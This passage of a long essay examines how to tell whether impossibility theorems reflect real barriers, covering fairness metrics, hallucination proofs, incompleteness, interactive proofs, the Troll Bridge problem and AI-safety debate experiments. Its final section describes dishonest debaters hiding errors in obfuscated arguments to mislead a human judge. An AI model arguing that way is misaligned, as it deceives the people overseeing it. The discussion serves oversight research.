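The first term of the equation, p/(1−p), is the odds of reoffending. The odds are 0.43 in group 1 and 0.67 in group 2, a factor of 1.56 that must appear in the other three numbers. In the second row, it appears entirely in the false-positive rate. In the third row, the difference in PPV accounts for part of it, and all three measures are within five percentage points of group 1's. A tolerance therefore lets a designer split the factor into parts that each look small, but does not remove it. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which gives a factor of about 1.63.

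Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give probabilities instead of yes-or-no ratings. They require calibration, which means that in each group 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. They also require the average score of non-reoffenders, *x*, to be the same in both groups, and the average score of reoffenders, *y*, to be the same too. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend, so for each group

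(1−p)x + py = p.

If the two base rates differ, these equations have only one common solution, x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. All three conditions can therefore hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. Suppose the three conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε. Then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε), or reoffenders in both groups have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε), where

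f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4).

Since f(ε) goes to zero with ε, giving up exact equality does not immediately remove the barrier. But because of the square root, f is large even for small tolerances, about 0.1 at 1% and about 0.32 at 5%. At 5%, the theorem rules nothing out for groups with base rates of 51% and 39%. Fair scores may still not exist for these groups, because the theorem gives only a necessary condition.

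### How much a tolerance buys

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted how many solutions appear as the tolerance grows. They varied every rate in steps of one percentage point, excluded perfect prediction, and used a program to list the combinations that satisfied Chouldechova's equation in both groups while keeping the differences between the groups in PPV, FNR and FPR within the tolerance. There were 3,640 solutions with no tolerance, all with equal base rates, and 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. The totals depend on the size of the steps, so only the growth is informative. With a tolerance of five points, solutions were still plentiful when the base rates differed by up to 20 points.

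They also derived a formula for a variant that replaces PPV with accuracy, the share of people whom the tool rates correctly. If the tolerance is γ and the base rates differ by Δ, the share of all pairs of FPR and FNR that qualify is 4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ², as long as γ is at most half of Δ. For base rates ten points apart, this share rises smoothly from 36% at a tolerance of one point to 64% at two points and 100% at five. But this variant can be satisfied even with no tolerance, because a tool that errs on 20% of reoffenders and 20% of non-reoffenders in both groups is 80% accurate in both, whatever the base rates. The counts for PPV are therefore better evidence about the original theorem.

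Bell and colleagues then used five real datasets, covering school exams, loans, diabetes and American census data, to form 32 pairs of an outcome to predict and a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. For each pair, an optimisation program searched for a list of people to select such that the ratio between groups stayed between 0.8 and 1.2 for each of the three measures. They capped the PPV at 70% so that the lists contained a realistic number of errors. The program found a suitable list of at least one length for 29 of the 32 pairs. The search used the true outcomes, so the result shows that fair selections exist, but Bell and colleagues leave open how to train a model that finds one.

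Bell and colleagues' search succeeded for travel time to work, where the base rates of racial groups differed by up to 20.6 points, but failed for an exam in German, where those of rural and urban pupils differed by only 18.4 points. They point out that the travel base rates lie closer to 50%. This matters because Chouldechova's equation uses the odds, which differ by a factor of 3.9 in the German case but only 2.4 in the travel case. The factor is at least 2.7 in all three failures.

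The choice of tolerance can also hide a large disparity. A five-point tolerance accepts false-positive rates of 0.2% and 4%, although one is 20 times the other, which is why Bell and colleagues used ratios in their experiments. But ratios can hide large disparities too. In the diabetes data, 90% of the women and 45% of the men had the disease, so the odds differ by a factor of about 11. The search still succeeded for lists of 5–10% of the patients. Suppose such a list has a PPV of 70% and a false-positive rate of 4% for both sexes. By the equation, it finds 11.5% of the diabetic men and only 1% of the diabetic women. It passes because the criterion compares the shares *missed*, 88.5% and 99%, whose ratio is close to 1.

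When groups have moderately different base rates, much of the barrier comes from requiring exact equality, provided that a gap of a few points is harmless in the application. When the odds differ several-fold, a small tolerance helps little, and a list that passes may pass only because the criterion does not detect the disparity.

### Agreement with probability 1

By contrast, a very small relaxation removes the barrier in the consensus theorem of Fischer, Lynch and Paterson. In 1983 the computer scientist Michael Ben-Or required only that the processors decide with probability 1, rather than in every run. In his protocol the processors exchange their bits in rounds, and a processor that finds too little support for either value picks its next bit at random. No two processors ever decide differently, whatever the random choices. A run can still go on for ever, but only if the random choices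 stay unfavourable, which has probability 0. However, no fixed number of rounds is always enough, and the expected number can grow exponentially with the number of processors.

### The claim that language models must hallucinate

A language model hallucinates when it produces a plausible but false statement. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used a diagonal argument to prove that no training can eliminate hallucination. They treat a language model as a computable function that returns an answer to every string of text, and they assume a ground truth *f* that gives each string exactly one correct answer. They count a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of training, it disagrees with *f* on at least one string.

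The proof lists all the models in some family, at every stage of training, as h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on, and all strings as s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. It then defines each f(sᵢ) to differ from hᵢ's output on sᵢ, so every model is wrong at least once. A second version makes f(sᵢ) differ from the outputs of all the models from h₀ to hᵢ on sᵢ, so every model is wrong on infinitely many strings. For example, h₅ is wrong on s₅ and every string after it.

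The order of the quantifiers weakens the conclusion. The proof fixes the models first and then constructs a truth that contradicts them, so it gives no reason to think that the truth about sharks or the solar system is of this kind. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over because their formal world is part of the real one, but that only shows that a model would fail on some conceivable questions. They also name some concrete tasks. For example, a model whose running time grows polynomially with the length of its input cannot list all 2ⁿ strings of *n* letters from a two-letter alphabet. This is a genuine limit, but every program with the same time limit shares it, and most of what people call hallucination concerns much easier questions.

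Limiting the length of the input removes the diagonal barrier. With 27 characters (the alphabet and a space), there are about 4 × 10²⁸ possible inputs of up to 20 characters. A finite table could hold the correct answer to each, and looking up an answer in a table is computable. The same is true for any finite limit. Nobody could build a table that large, but the theorem does not cover obstacles of size.

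Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, kept the infinite set of inputs but relaxed "every input" to "almost every input". They first strengthened the negative result by constructing a single ground truth on which *every* computable model errs infinitely often. No program can compute this truth, since that program would be a model that never errs. They then proved that one training procedure can push the probability of hallucination below any chosen level, for this truth or any other and for any fixed probability distribution over questions, given enough training examples that are all correctly answered and drawn from the same distribution as the later questions.

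Both results can be true because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. For example, if 1 is drawn with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, the infinitely many numbers greater than 20 have a combined probability of less than one in a million.

The procedure in the proof, called Rote Memorizer, stores every question it has seen with its answer and returns an empty string for any other question. There are only finitely many questions up to a given length, and questions beyond some length are rare, so enough data will cover nearly everything that users ask. But by the formula, covering questions of up to 20 characters requires more than 10³⁰ examples. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge that the amount can be huge and prove that, without further assumptions about language, no procedure can do much better. They use Rote Memorizer only to prove their result.

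With correct training data, the memoriser also never states anything false. It fails only by leaving blanks, which the definition counts as hallucinations. If a blank counted as "I don't know", the memoriser would never hallucinate, even on an infinite set of inputs. The diagonal argument therefore rules out a model that answers every question correctly, but not one that stays silent when it has no answer. Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will be wrong under some ground truth. That ground truth may again be one constructed for the proof.

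Suzuki and colleagues conclude that hallucinations in practice must come from the data or the algorithm, not from limits on computability. They are right in the sense that some combination of data and algorithm would avoid nearly all hallucinations, but nobody can construct the combination used in their proof. Their result therefore shows that the diagonal argument is a poor explanation of the errors users see, but it doesn't provide a better explanation.

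*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) offers a statistical explanation instead. It argues that the objectives optimised in training lead to errors even when the training data contain none. One of its examples is a question about the title of a researcher's dissertation, which three popular models all answered with a wrong title and year. Such a fact follows no pattern, so a model that has rarely or never seen it can only guess or abstain. Grading affects this choice. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong or missing one, a guess with a 10% chance of success earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a third of a point, the same guess would average −0.2 points.

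| | Xu and colleagues | Suzuki and colleagues | *Why Language Models Hallucinate* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | All strings, with no probabilities | All strings, drawn from a fixed distribution | Prompts, some about facts without a pattern |
| Training data | Correct, with no limit on the amount | Correct, from the same distribution as later questions, and as much as necessary | Errors arise even if the data are correct |
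| "I don't know" | Wrong unless *f* prescribes it | Acceptable only where the ground truth allows it | A valid answer that common grading does not reward |

This statistical difficulty can arise even when there are finitely many inputs and the truth isn't constructed to contradict the model, so limiting the length of inputs or ignoring rare ones leaves most of it in place. It shrinks when the model is given more of the relevant facts or is allowed to abstain without penalty.

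A more recent paper, *Innovation* (2026), uses a framework that Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala introduced in 2024. The framework assumes that the set of possible statements is finite and that the model produces statements without a prompt. A "fact" is any statement that can occur in the source of the training documents, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it produces a true statement that Wikipedia lacks. The framework also includes an exact demand, because a model hallucinates if it gives *any* positive probability to a statement that is not a fact. Language models normally choose the next word by a method that gives every word some positive probability, so practically all of them hallucinate by this definition, and the useful question is how often. Kalai and Vempala had already given a lower bound on that rate in 2024 for models with well-calibrated probabilities.

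### No-free-lunch theorems

"No free lunch" theorems concern a different demand, that a method do well on average over all possible worlds. Suppose a learner has seen ten 1s in a row and has to predict the next digit, which is 0 or 1. Half of all possible continuations begin with 1 and half with 0. Averaged over all of them, every prediction rule is right half the time, so no rule is better than a coin toss.

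The calculation is correct, but it gives equal weight to worlds where patterns continue and worlds where they break off. If patterns continue with probability *q*, a learner who follows them is right with probability *q*. The barrier is complete at *q* = 0.5 and weakens steadily as *q* rises. *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, makes the same objection in general terms. It argues that the real universe is far more orderly than a random one, so a limit on the average over all universes may not apply to it. It adds that an argument of this kind against machine intelligence in general would prove too much, because it would also rule out the human brain.

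Suzuki and colleagues' enormous data requirement has the same source. They chose to assume nothing about language, so the learner can't use what it sees of one question to learn about any other and has to memorise them all. Real language has regularities that a learner can use, and Suzuki and colleagues recommend building these into future theorems.

Arbital also names a limit of this kind that does hold in our universe, the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out perpetual motion machines. Relaxing "never" to "almost never" doesn't make these machines practical. Entropy sometimes falls by chance in very small systems, but the probability drops exponentially with the size of the fall, so an engine large enough to be useful would still have almost no chance of working.

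### When the rare cases matter most

Relaxing a demand can also remove the part of the problem that made it worth solving. Suzuki and colleagues accept that whether rare errors are tolerable depends on the field. They compare hallucinations with data compression, where a theorem by Claude Shannon lets engineers ignore a large set of messages because their combined probability is tiny. The comparison works when all errors do about the same harm, but a patient can't undo a wrong dose the way a computer can resend a garbled file. If one system makes a $1 mistake on 1% of questions and another makes a $1 million mistake on one question in a million, the second errs 10,000 times less often but costs 100 times as much on average.

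The guarantee also assumes that later questions come from the same distribution as the training data. Rote Memorizer fails on exactly the questions it has not seen, and emergencies tend to produce unfamiliar ones. An attacker can also search for inputs that make a system fail. A set of inputs that has a one-in-a-billion probability under normal use can then make up most of what the system receives, so the worst case matters again.

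Where a rare failure would do serious harm, it is safer to keep the requirement that a system always succeed and narrow the range of tasks, as programmers do when they allow only loops with fixed bounds. Xu and colleagues suggest a similar approach for language models, using "fences", or lists of critical tasks that nobody should fully automate with them. A fence keeps people from relying on the model alone where an error would be unacceptable, though it does not make the model more reliable.

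## Deriving the difficulty again in a different framework

A barrier that comes from one formalism should be hard to reproduce in another. A theorist can therefore keep the same goal, state the problem in different mathematics, and see whether the same difficulty follows. This test can mislead if the frameworks share an assumption. Three no-go theorems on mixed symmetries agreed, but all three used Lie algebras. A second derivation is stronger evidence that a barrier is genuine if it would probably have failed had the barrier been an artifact.

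Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose a theorist begins with even odds that a barrier is genuine. If it is, a derivation in a second framework will succeed with probability 0.9 (people can miss a proof that exists). If the barrier is an artifact, the derivation will succeed with probability 0.3. After a success, the probability that the barrier is genuine is

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

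If the second framework shares the suspect assumption, the derivation would probably succeed in either case. Raising 0.3 to 0.8 gives 0.9/1.7, or 53%.

| Second framework | Probability of "genuine" after a success | After a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lacks the suspect assumption | 75% | 12.5% |
| Shares it | 53% | 33% |

A theorist would need ten successes in frameworks that share the assumption to get past 75%. Even ten is too few, because the calculation treats the successes as independent.

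### The debate over robustness analysis

Scientists call a result robust if they can reach it by several different means. *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) begins its history of the debate with the population biologist Richard Levins. In 1966 Levins wanted to know whether a model's result came from the biology or from the model's simplifications, which he knew to be false. He advised treating the same problem with several models that simplify differently but share one biological assumption. He wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", meaning that a result on which such models agree is unlikely to depend on their separate simplifications.

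A standard example is the Volterra principle, that a poison which kills both predators and prey will increase the prey and reduce the predators. In the simplest model, the average number of prey is proportional to the predators' death rate, and the average number of predators is proportional to the prey's growth rate. The poison raises the first rate and lowers the second. The model also lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, which no real population does. But adding a limit doesn't reverse either change, so the result doesn't depend on that simplification.

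William Wimsatt noted in 1981 that if each of *n* methods misleads with probability *p*, independently of the others, all of them mislead with probability *p*ⁿ. Three such methods that each mislead 30% of the time would all mislead at once only 2.7% of the time. But if 20 of those 30 percentage points come from an assumption that all three methods share, the probability that all three mislead is still about 20%, and adding more methods that share the assumption will never bring it below that.

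Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, objected that Levins's models cannot be independent, because he requires them to share an assumption. They also asked why agreement among the models should count at all. If one of the models were known to be true, anything they all implied would be true. But biologists know that all of them are false, and comparing false models adds no observation of the world.

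Michael Weisberg replied in *Robustness Analysis* (2006) that robust theorems can be confirmed to some degree without direct evidence. On his account, such a theorem says that if a system has the common structure, then, other things being equal, it will show the common result. Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni, in *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), defended robustness analysis in economics, where it is hard to tell which idealisations do harm. Kuorikoski and colleagues (2012) point out that one can learn which assumptions a result really needs by comparing derivations with different technical assumptions, which they call tractability assumptions. Lehtinen later limited the claim further, arguing that agreement strengthens the link between the core of a model and its result but does not by itself make the result probable.

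This limited claim is enough for a theorist who suspects that a barrier depends on a technical assumption. That is a question about derivations, so another derivation can answer it without new observations. Orzack and Sober's objection applies again if someone concludes that real systems will meet the barrier, because all the frameworks may share a false substantive assumption.

### Ruling out a rival explanation

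Schupbach argues that independence is the wrong standard. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains of the plant *Clarkia pulchella* jiggling in water. He tried other pollen in case the grains' unusual shape was the cause, then powdered minerals in case the cause was a vital force in living matter. The motion persisted each time. These experiments were nearly identical, and a fault in how Brown suspended the particles could have spoiled all of them. Each was still worth doing because it ruled out an explanation that the earlier ones had left open.

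So Schupbach requires a new method to discriminate between the favoured hypothesis and a rival. The favoured hypothesis should explain well why the method gives the same result, and the rival should explain well why it would not. The invented numbers 0.9 and 0.3 represent this difference. The same comparison can expose an artifact. Early electron micrographs of bacteria showed bag-shaped structures, which biologists named mesosomes, but they appeared only with certain ways of preparing the sample.

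For an impossibility result, the procedure is as follows:

1. State the rival explanation in full: "The difficulty arises because the formalism has feature X."
2. Choose a framework that lacks X but can still express the goal. It may resemble the first framework in every other way.
3. Before starting, estimate how likely the derivation is to succeed if X is responsible.
4. If the derivation succeeds, check that the new theorem concerns the same goal. If it fails, find the line that needed X.

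The procedure only eliminates rivals that somebody has thought of, and in 1967 hardly anyone thought of Lie algebras.

### Gödel, Turing and Chaitin on incompleteness

Several people reached the same barrier, the limits of formal proof, by different routes. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference that let a computer check any proof. For every statement in its language, a complete system proves either the statement or its negation. In what follows, F is a system that can express ordinary arithmetic and proves only true statements.

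In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G about numbers that is true exactly if F does not prove G. If F proved G, then G would be false, but F proves no falsehoods. So F does not prove G, which makes G true. The negation of G is therefore false, so F can't prove that either.

Alan Turing's 1936 theorem on the halting problem gives another proof. Suppose F could settle every statement of the form "program P stops on input x". A computer could then go through F's proofs one by one until it found one that settled the statement. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do, so F must leave some of these statements open.

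In the early 1970s Gregory Chaitin found a third route, through the complexity of a string of symbols, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Consider a program that searches F's proofs for one of the form "the complexity of string s is more than 20,000 bits" and prints the first such s. The search might take 10,000 bits, and writing down the number 20,000 takes 15 more. If the search ever succeeded, a program of 10,015 bits would print a string that no program under 20,000 bits can print. So F never proves such a statement about any string, although it is true of all but finitely many strings.

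The later derivations answer objections that a sceptic could have raised to Gödel's proof. Gödel wrote it for *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's system, and for related systems, so a sceptic could have blamed their details. Turing's definition of computation covers every system whose proofs a machine can check, and in a 1963 note Gödel credited it with making a fully general version of his theorem possible. A sceptic could also have blamed the strange sentence G, which concerns its own provability, but Chaitin's unprovable statements are about the complexity of particular strings.

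Still, the proofs have much in common. In 1969 the mathematician William Lawvere published a theorem that covers many diagonal arguments. Suppose a list contains, for each item *a* in a set A, a function e_a from A to another set B. If the list contains *every* function from A to B (or every function of some suitable kind, such as the computable ones), then every function *t* from B to itself leaves some value unchanged. To see this, define

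f(a) = t(e_a(a)).

Since f is on the list, it equals e_c for some c. Then e_c(c) = f(c) = t(e_c(c)), so t leaves the value e_c(c) unchanged.

Let B contain only "stops" and "runs forever", and let *t* swap them. Since *t* changes both values, the list cannot be complete. The function f is Turing's program D, which does the opposite of whatever H reports. In Gödel's case, the same construction produces G. Chaitin's proof fits less neatly because it doesn't swap values along a diagonal, but it too uses F's own proofs to show a limit on what F can prove.

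This common structure makes the three results weaker as separate pieces of evidence, because once someone has found one diagonal argument, finding another in related terms is much less surprising. But it also suggests a cause, which we can test by removing it. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that arithmetic with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that an algorithm can settle every statement in it. Addition alone is too weak to encode proofs as numbers, so the diagonal construction cannot be built.

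Whether the barrier is genuine therefore depends on whether the real problem needs that structure. A method that works for all programs has to handle programs that take the texts of other programs as input, so the diagonal argument applies.

### Oracles and interactive proofs

Sometimes the second framework is the only one in which anyone has a proof. This happened in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Suppose a logical formula has 100 variables, each of which can be true or false. Showing one assignment that makes the formula true is enough to prove that such an assignment exists. Problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs like this form the class NP. Proving that *no* assignment works looks much harder, since there are about 10³⁰ assignments. That problem belongs to coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have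 such proofs.

In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier, who has limited time but may toss coins, and tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true. The verifier should almost always accept a true claim from an honest prover and almost always reject a false one, whatever the prover does. IP is the class of problems with such proofs. In 1986 Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser wanted to know whether IP contains all of coNP.

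They answered the question in a world with an oracle, a black box that any program can use to check in one step whether a given string belongs to some fixed set A. A simplified argument shows how an oracle can block interactive proofs. Let the claim be "A contains no string of length 100", and suppose a prover can convince the verifier when this is true. The verifier has time to ask the oracle about perhaps a million strings, but there are about 10³⁰ strings of that length, so there is some string the verifier is almost certain not to ask about. If we add that string to A, the claim becomes false, but the same prover still convinces the verifier. Repeating this for every possible verifier, with longer and longer strings, yields an oracle relative to which some coNP problem has no interactive proof.

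Fortnow and Sipser conjectured that the same was true without an oracle. In 1989 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan proved the opposite, that every problem in coNP has an interactive proof. Adi Shamir then extended the result to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, however long the computation takes. PSPACE also contains everything in IP, so IP = PSPACE.

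Their method turns logic into algebra. Take the formula "(x or y) and not x and not y", which no assignment satisfies. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then replace "not x" with 1 − x, "and" with multiplication, and "x or y" with x + y − xy:

p(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y).

This polynomial is 1 for an assignment that satisfies the formula and 0 for one that doesn't, so the prover has to show that its four values add up to 0. The conversation goes like this:

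1. The prover sends g(x) = p(x, 0) + p(x, 1), which works out as x − x².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 0 and picks a random number, say 5. Since g(5) = −20, the prover must now show that p(5, 0) + p(5, 1) = −20.
3. The prover sends h(y) = p(5, y) = −4(5 − 4y)(1 − y).
4. The verifier checks that h(0) + h(1) = −20, picks another random number, say 3, and finds that h(3) = −56.
5. The verifier calculates p(5, 3) directly from the formula and also gets −56, so it accepts.

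A prover who lies about the total must send a wrong polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few values, so comparing them at a random number from a large range almost always exposes the lie. (Real protocols calculate modulo a large prime.) With 100 variables, the verifier needs 100 rounds instead of about 10³⁰ checks.

The last step explains why the oracle result did not carry over. The verifier evaluated the formula at x = 5 and y = 3, which are not truth values. It can't do this if part of the formula is a question to an oracle, because the oracle answers only questions about strings of 0s and 1s. In *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* (1994), Fortnow tested this explanation by giving the oracle information about a polynomial that extends its answers to other numbers, and IP = PSPACE held again. He rejected another explanation, that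 interactive proofs rely on checking a computation in small local pieces, because that property still holds when an oracle is added, if machines have reasonable access to the oracle.

In *Relativization*, Hartmanis, Chang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to how many oracle queries each machine can make. A PSPACE machine can query exponentially many strings, but a verifier can query only a small number in any one interaction. The oracle result therefore depends on how much hidden information each machine can access. In the original problem nothing is hidden, because the verifier has the whole formula.

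Chor, Goldreich and Hastad (1990), in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False*, proved that coNP lies outside IP for almost all oracles, so Fortnow and Sipser's result did not depend on an unusually awkward oracle. This contradicted Charles Bennett and John Gill's 1981 proposal that choosing an oracle at random would avoid such awkward cases, and that whatever holds for almost all oracles also holds without one. Almost all of these infinitely many oracle frameworks give the wrong answer. Their agreement is weak evidence because each has a black box that the original problem lacks.

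In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay found one oracle that makes P, the class of quickly solvable problems, equal to NP, and another that makes them different. Many researchers came to think that questions whose answers depend on the oracle in this way were beyond existing mathematics. John Hopcroft wrote in 1984 that nobody had yet solved one. But Hartmanis and colleagues point out that Hopcroft himself had already done so in 1977, with Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant. They proved that strictly more problems can be solved with a given amount of memory than with the same amount of time, and Hartmanis and colleagues construct an oracle for which this is false.

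Oracle results do establish limits on methods of proof. If a proof still works when every machine gets the same oracle, but some oracle makes its conclusion false, the proof contains an error. Fortnow noted that nearly all results in complexity theory until then, apart from those on interactive proofs, had proofs that still worked with an oracle, so researchers can still use the Baker, Gill and Solovay result to identify arguments that cannot settle P versus NP. *Affine Relativization*, a later proposal, gives the oracle algebraic structure, reproduces the proof that IP contains PSPACE within this framework, and identifies other statements that such methods still cannot prove.

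The oracle world may be the right one for a different problem. Some alignment researchers want a person to judge the arguments of a much more capable AI system. A person's judgement is a black box that nobody can evaluate at x = 5, so the failure of the algebraic method is a genuine obstacle here. Two provers with opposite aims avoid it, because one defends a claim and the other attacks it while the judge answers only ordinary questions. In the mathematical model, this approach works for all of PSPACE, whatever the oracle.

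### The Troll Bridge problem

Researchers in agent foundations, the part of alignment research that studies idealised reasoners, have derived the same problem in several frameworks. Abram Demski describes it in *Troll Bridge* (2019) and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10 if all goes well, or stay where it is, for a payoff of 0. If the agent crosses for a "dumb reason", a troll under the bridge will blow it up, and the payoff is −10.

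In the first version, the agent relies on Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, my payoff is such and such", and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it proves nothing useful, it stays. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, meaning that PA proves a contradiction.

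The argument uses Löb's theorem. If PA proves "if PA proves S, then S", the theorem says that PA also proves S itself. Let S be the statement "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following reasoning takes place within PA:

1. Suppose PA proves S, and suppose the agent nevertheless crosses.
2. By its program, the agent crosses only if it has found a proof that crossing gives something better than −10.
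3. PA then proves two different payoffs for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. But PA can also follow the agent's computation, which ends in crossing, so it proves that the agent does cross. PA is therefore inconsistent.
5. So the troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. This establishes "if PA proves S, then S". By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent finds this proof, along with a proof that staying gives 0, and stays. (Demski's first version applies Löb's theorem inside an assumption, which a commenter rightly questioned. Making the assumptions in the order above, as his later versions do, avoids the problem.)

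If PA is consistent, the bridge would have been safe. Demski excuses the agent for staying, since an agent that acts only on proof cannot prove that its own logic is consistent. He objects to its certainty that the bridge would explode, as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Defenders of proof-based agents reply that the inference is sound because, given the agent's program, crossing despite a proof that the bridge would explode would show that its logic was inconsistent.

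The difficulty might come from acting only on proof, so the second version uses an agent that weighs probabilities. It gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove and 0 to whatever it can refute, and it chooses the action with the higher expected payoff. It also follows a "chicken rule": if it is certain it won't take an action, it takes that action. This rule blocks a known failure, in which an agent proves that it won't cross, can then derive any conclusion about what would happen if it did, and so could reject a good action on worthless grounds. With the rule, a consistent agent never proves that it won't cross.

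The troll now blows up the bridge if the chicken rule makes the agent cross. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing gives −10. Then it prefers to stay, so only the chicken rule could make it cross, and in that case the bridge explodes. Löb's theorem again turns this into a proof that crossing gives −10.

This is a clear mistake for an agent that is supposed to weigh risks. If it thought the bridge had a 1% chance of exploding, crossing would be worth 9.8 on average. Instead it is certain of an explosion, so it stays, and it would stay even if the penalty for an explosion were only 0.000001. So the need for proof is at most part of the cause.

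Demski goes on to several other designs:

| Agent design | What happens | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acts on proofs | Stays | Proof |
| Weighs probabilities, with the chicken rule | Stays | Proof |
| The same, with occasional random exploration | Stays, except when exploring | Proof |
| Logical induction, which refines its probabilities for mathematical statements over time, with exploration | May cross safely for a long time, then stops | Claim, with the proof omitted |
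| Proof-length counterfactuals, which generalise the chicken rule | Stays | Claim |
| Reinforcement learning without logical reasoning | Crosses if its initial expectations are high enough | Informal argument |
| Expectations learned from experience, even against a proof | Crosses | Claim in the comments |

The logical induction case is the most striking, because the agent stops crossing a bridge it has crossed many times. It is also the least secure of the main results. A commenter pointed out that a limited reasoner may not have found the proof that deters crossing, and may cross in the meantime. Demski replied that resource-bounded versions of Löb's theorem should apply to such reasoners, but he conceded that this requires further assumptions.

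The later versions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because in each one the troll punishes whatever unusual route might lead that particular agent across. When a commenter objected that the result depended on the proof-based agent's default action, Demski proposed a troll that also blows up the bridge if the agent reaches its default. He defends this tailoring by arguing that the troll should punish only what a design's own supporters would regard as bad reasoning. But if a theorist can adjust the scenario until the proof works, the proof will often work even when the barrier is an artifact. In the invented numbers, the chance of that happening rises from 0.3 towards 0.8.

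The affected designs also share two suspect features. Demski notes that they all use some version of the chicken rule. Even the first agent has one built in, because if it proved that it won't cross, it could also prove that crossing leads to +10, and it would then cross. Demski is reluctant to drop the rule because that would bring back the worthless proofs it was meant to block. These designs also treat "PA proves that crossing leads to −10" as settling what to expect from crossing. The reinforcement learner and the agent with learned expectations do not, and both can cross.

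Another commenter proposed letting an agent stop thinking when a line of thought looks harmful. Demski answers that the proof is short, so the agent would have to stop before its beliefs became reliable. He prefers learned expectations, which would let an agent that has crossed many similar bridges expect to cross this one safely. The drawback is that its expectations about an action could then contradict what it can prove.

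## Looking for the same difficulty in real systems

A second derivation compares one piece of mathematics with another, and both may contain the same false assumption about the world. Observation can help here. If a barrier limits reasoners or programs in general, some people, organisations, software or trained models should already be running into it. The search has four steps:

1. Restate the barrier without its mathematics. Say who fails to do what, and which feature of the situation causes the failure.
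2. Predict what that failure would look like in people, organisations, software or trained models.
3. Look for it, beginning where the conditions of the theorem hold most fully.
4. If the trouble turns up, compare cases with and without the feature. Trouble that remains when the feature is absent has some other cause.

The difficulty in the consensus theorem can also arise when a committee has to agree on a date by letter. Suppose the post may take any length of time and one member may have died. When a reply is missing, the others can't know whether it is late or will never come. If the post always arrived within a week and members always answered the same day, the others could stop waiting after two weeks. So the difficulty depends on the lack of time limits, as it does in the theorem.

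A search can end in three ways:

- Someone finds an analogue, and it depends on the right feature. This is good evidence that the barrier does not come from the formalism alone.
- Nobody finds one, but there is a reason to expect it only later, for instance because no existing system meets the theorem's conditions. The search then says little either way. The reason should name what would have to change, or it could excuse any failure to find the trouble.
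- Nobody finds one, and nobody knows of a reason. This counts against the barrier, since real systems probably have a way round it that the formalism leaves out.

People can disagree about which of these has happened. For example, humans rely on their own future judgement without proof that it is sound, and theorists dispute whether this counts against the Löbian obstacle, a difficulty for agents that must trust their successors' proofs.

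### Obfuscated arguments in debates between people

In the alignment proposal called "debate", two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge picks the winner. The proof that this works for all of PSPACE assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of the method with people as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. The first judges, recruited online, often paid too little attention, so the researchers began screening candidates. Judges had to get all five critical-reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics problem *wrong*. They were therefore careful people who probably couldn't work out the answers themselves.

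The researchers repaired several weaknesses that dishonest debaters had found in the rules, but one failure remained. A dishonest debater could often present a long argument in which only a few steps were wrong and neither debater knew which. The honest debater knew that the conclusion was false, but could only answer that each step had a small chance of being wrong. That answer doesn't help the judge, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument.

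Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Fast tests show that it is not prime, but nobody has found its factors. Suppose a debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. One of those two statements must be false. An opponent who could always tell which one was false could keep halving the range until they found a factor, but nobody knows how to find one. The judge might accept that factoring is hard and that the opponent's failure to find the error is therefore little evidence for the claim, so Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to defeat a real debate. In the physics debates, they found no such sign by which a judge could recognize the dishonest arguments.

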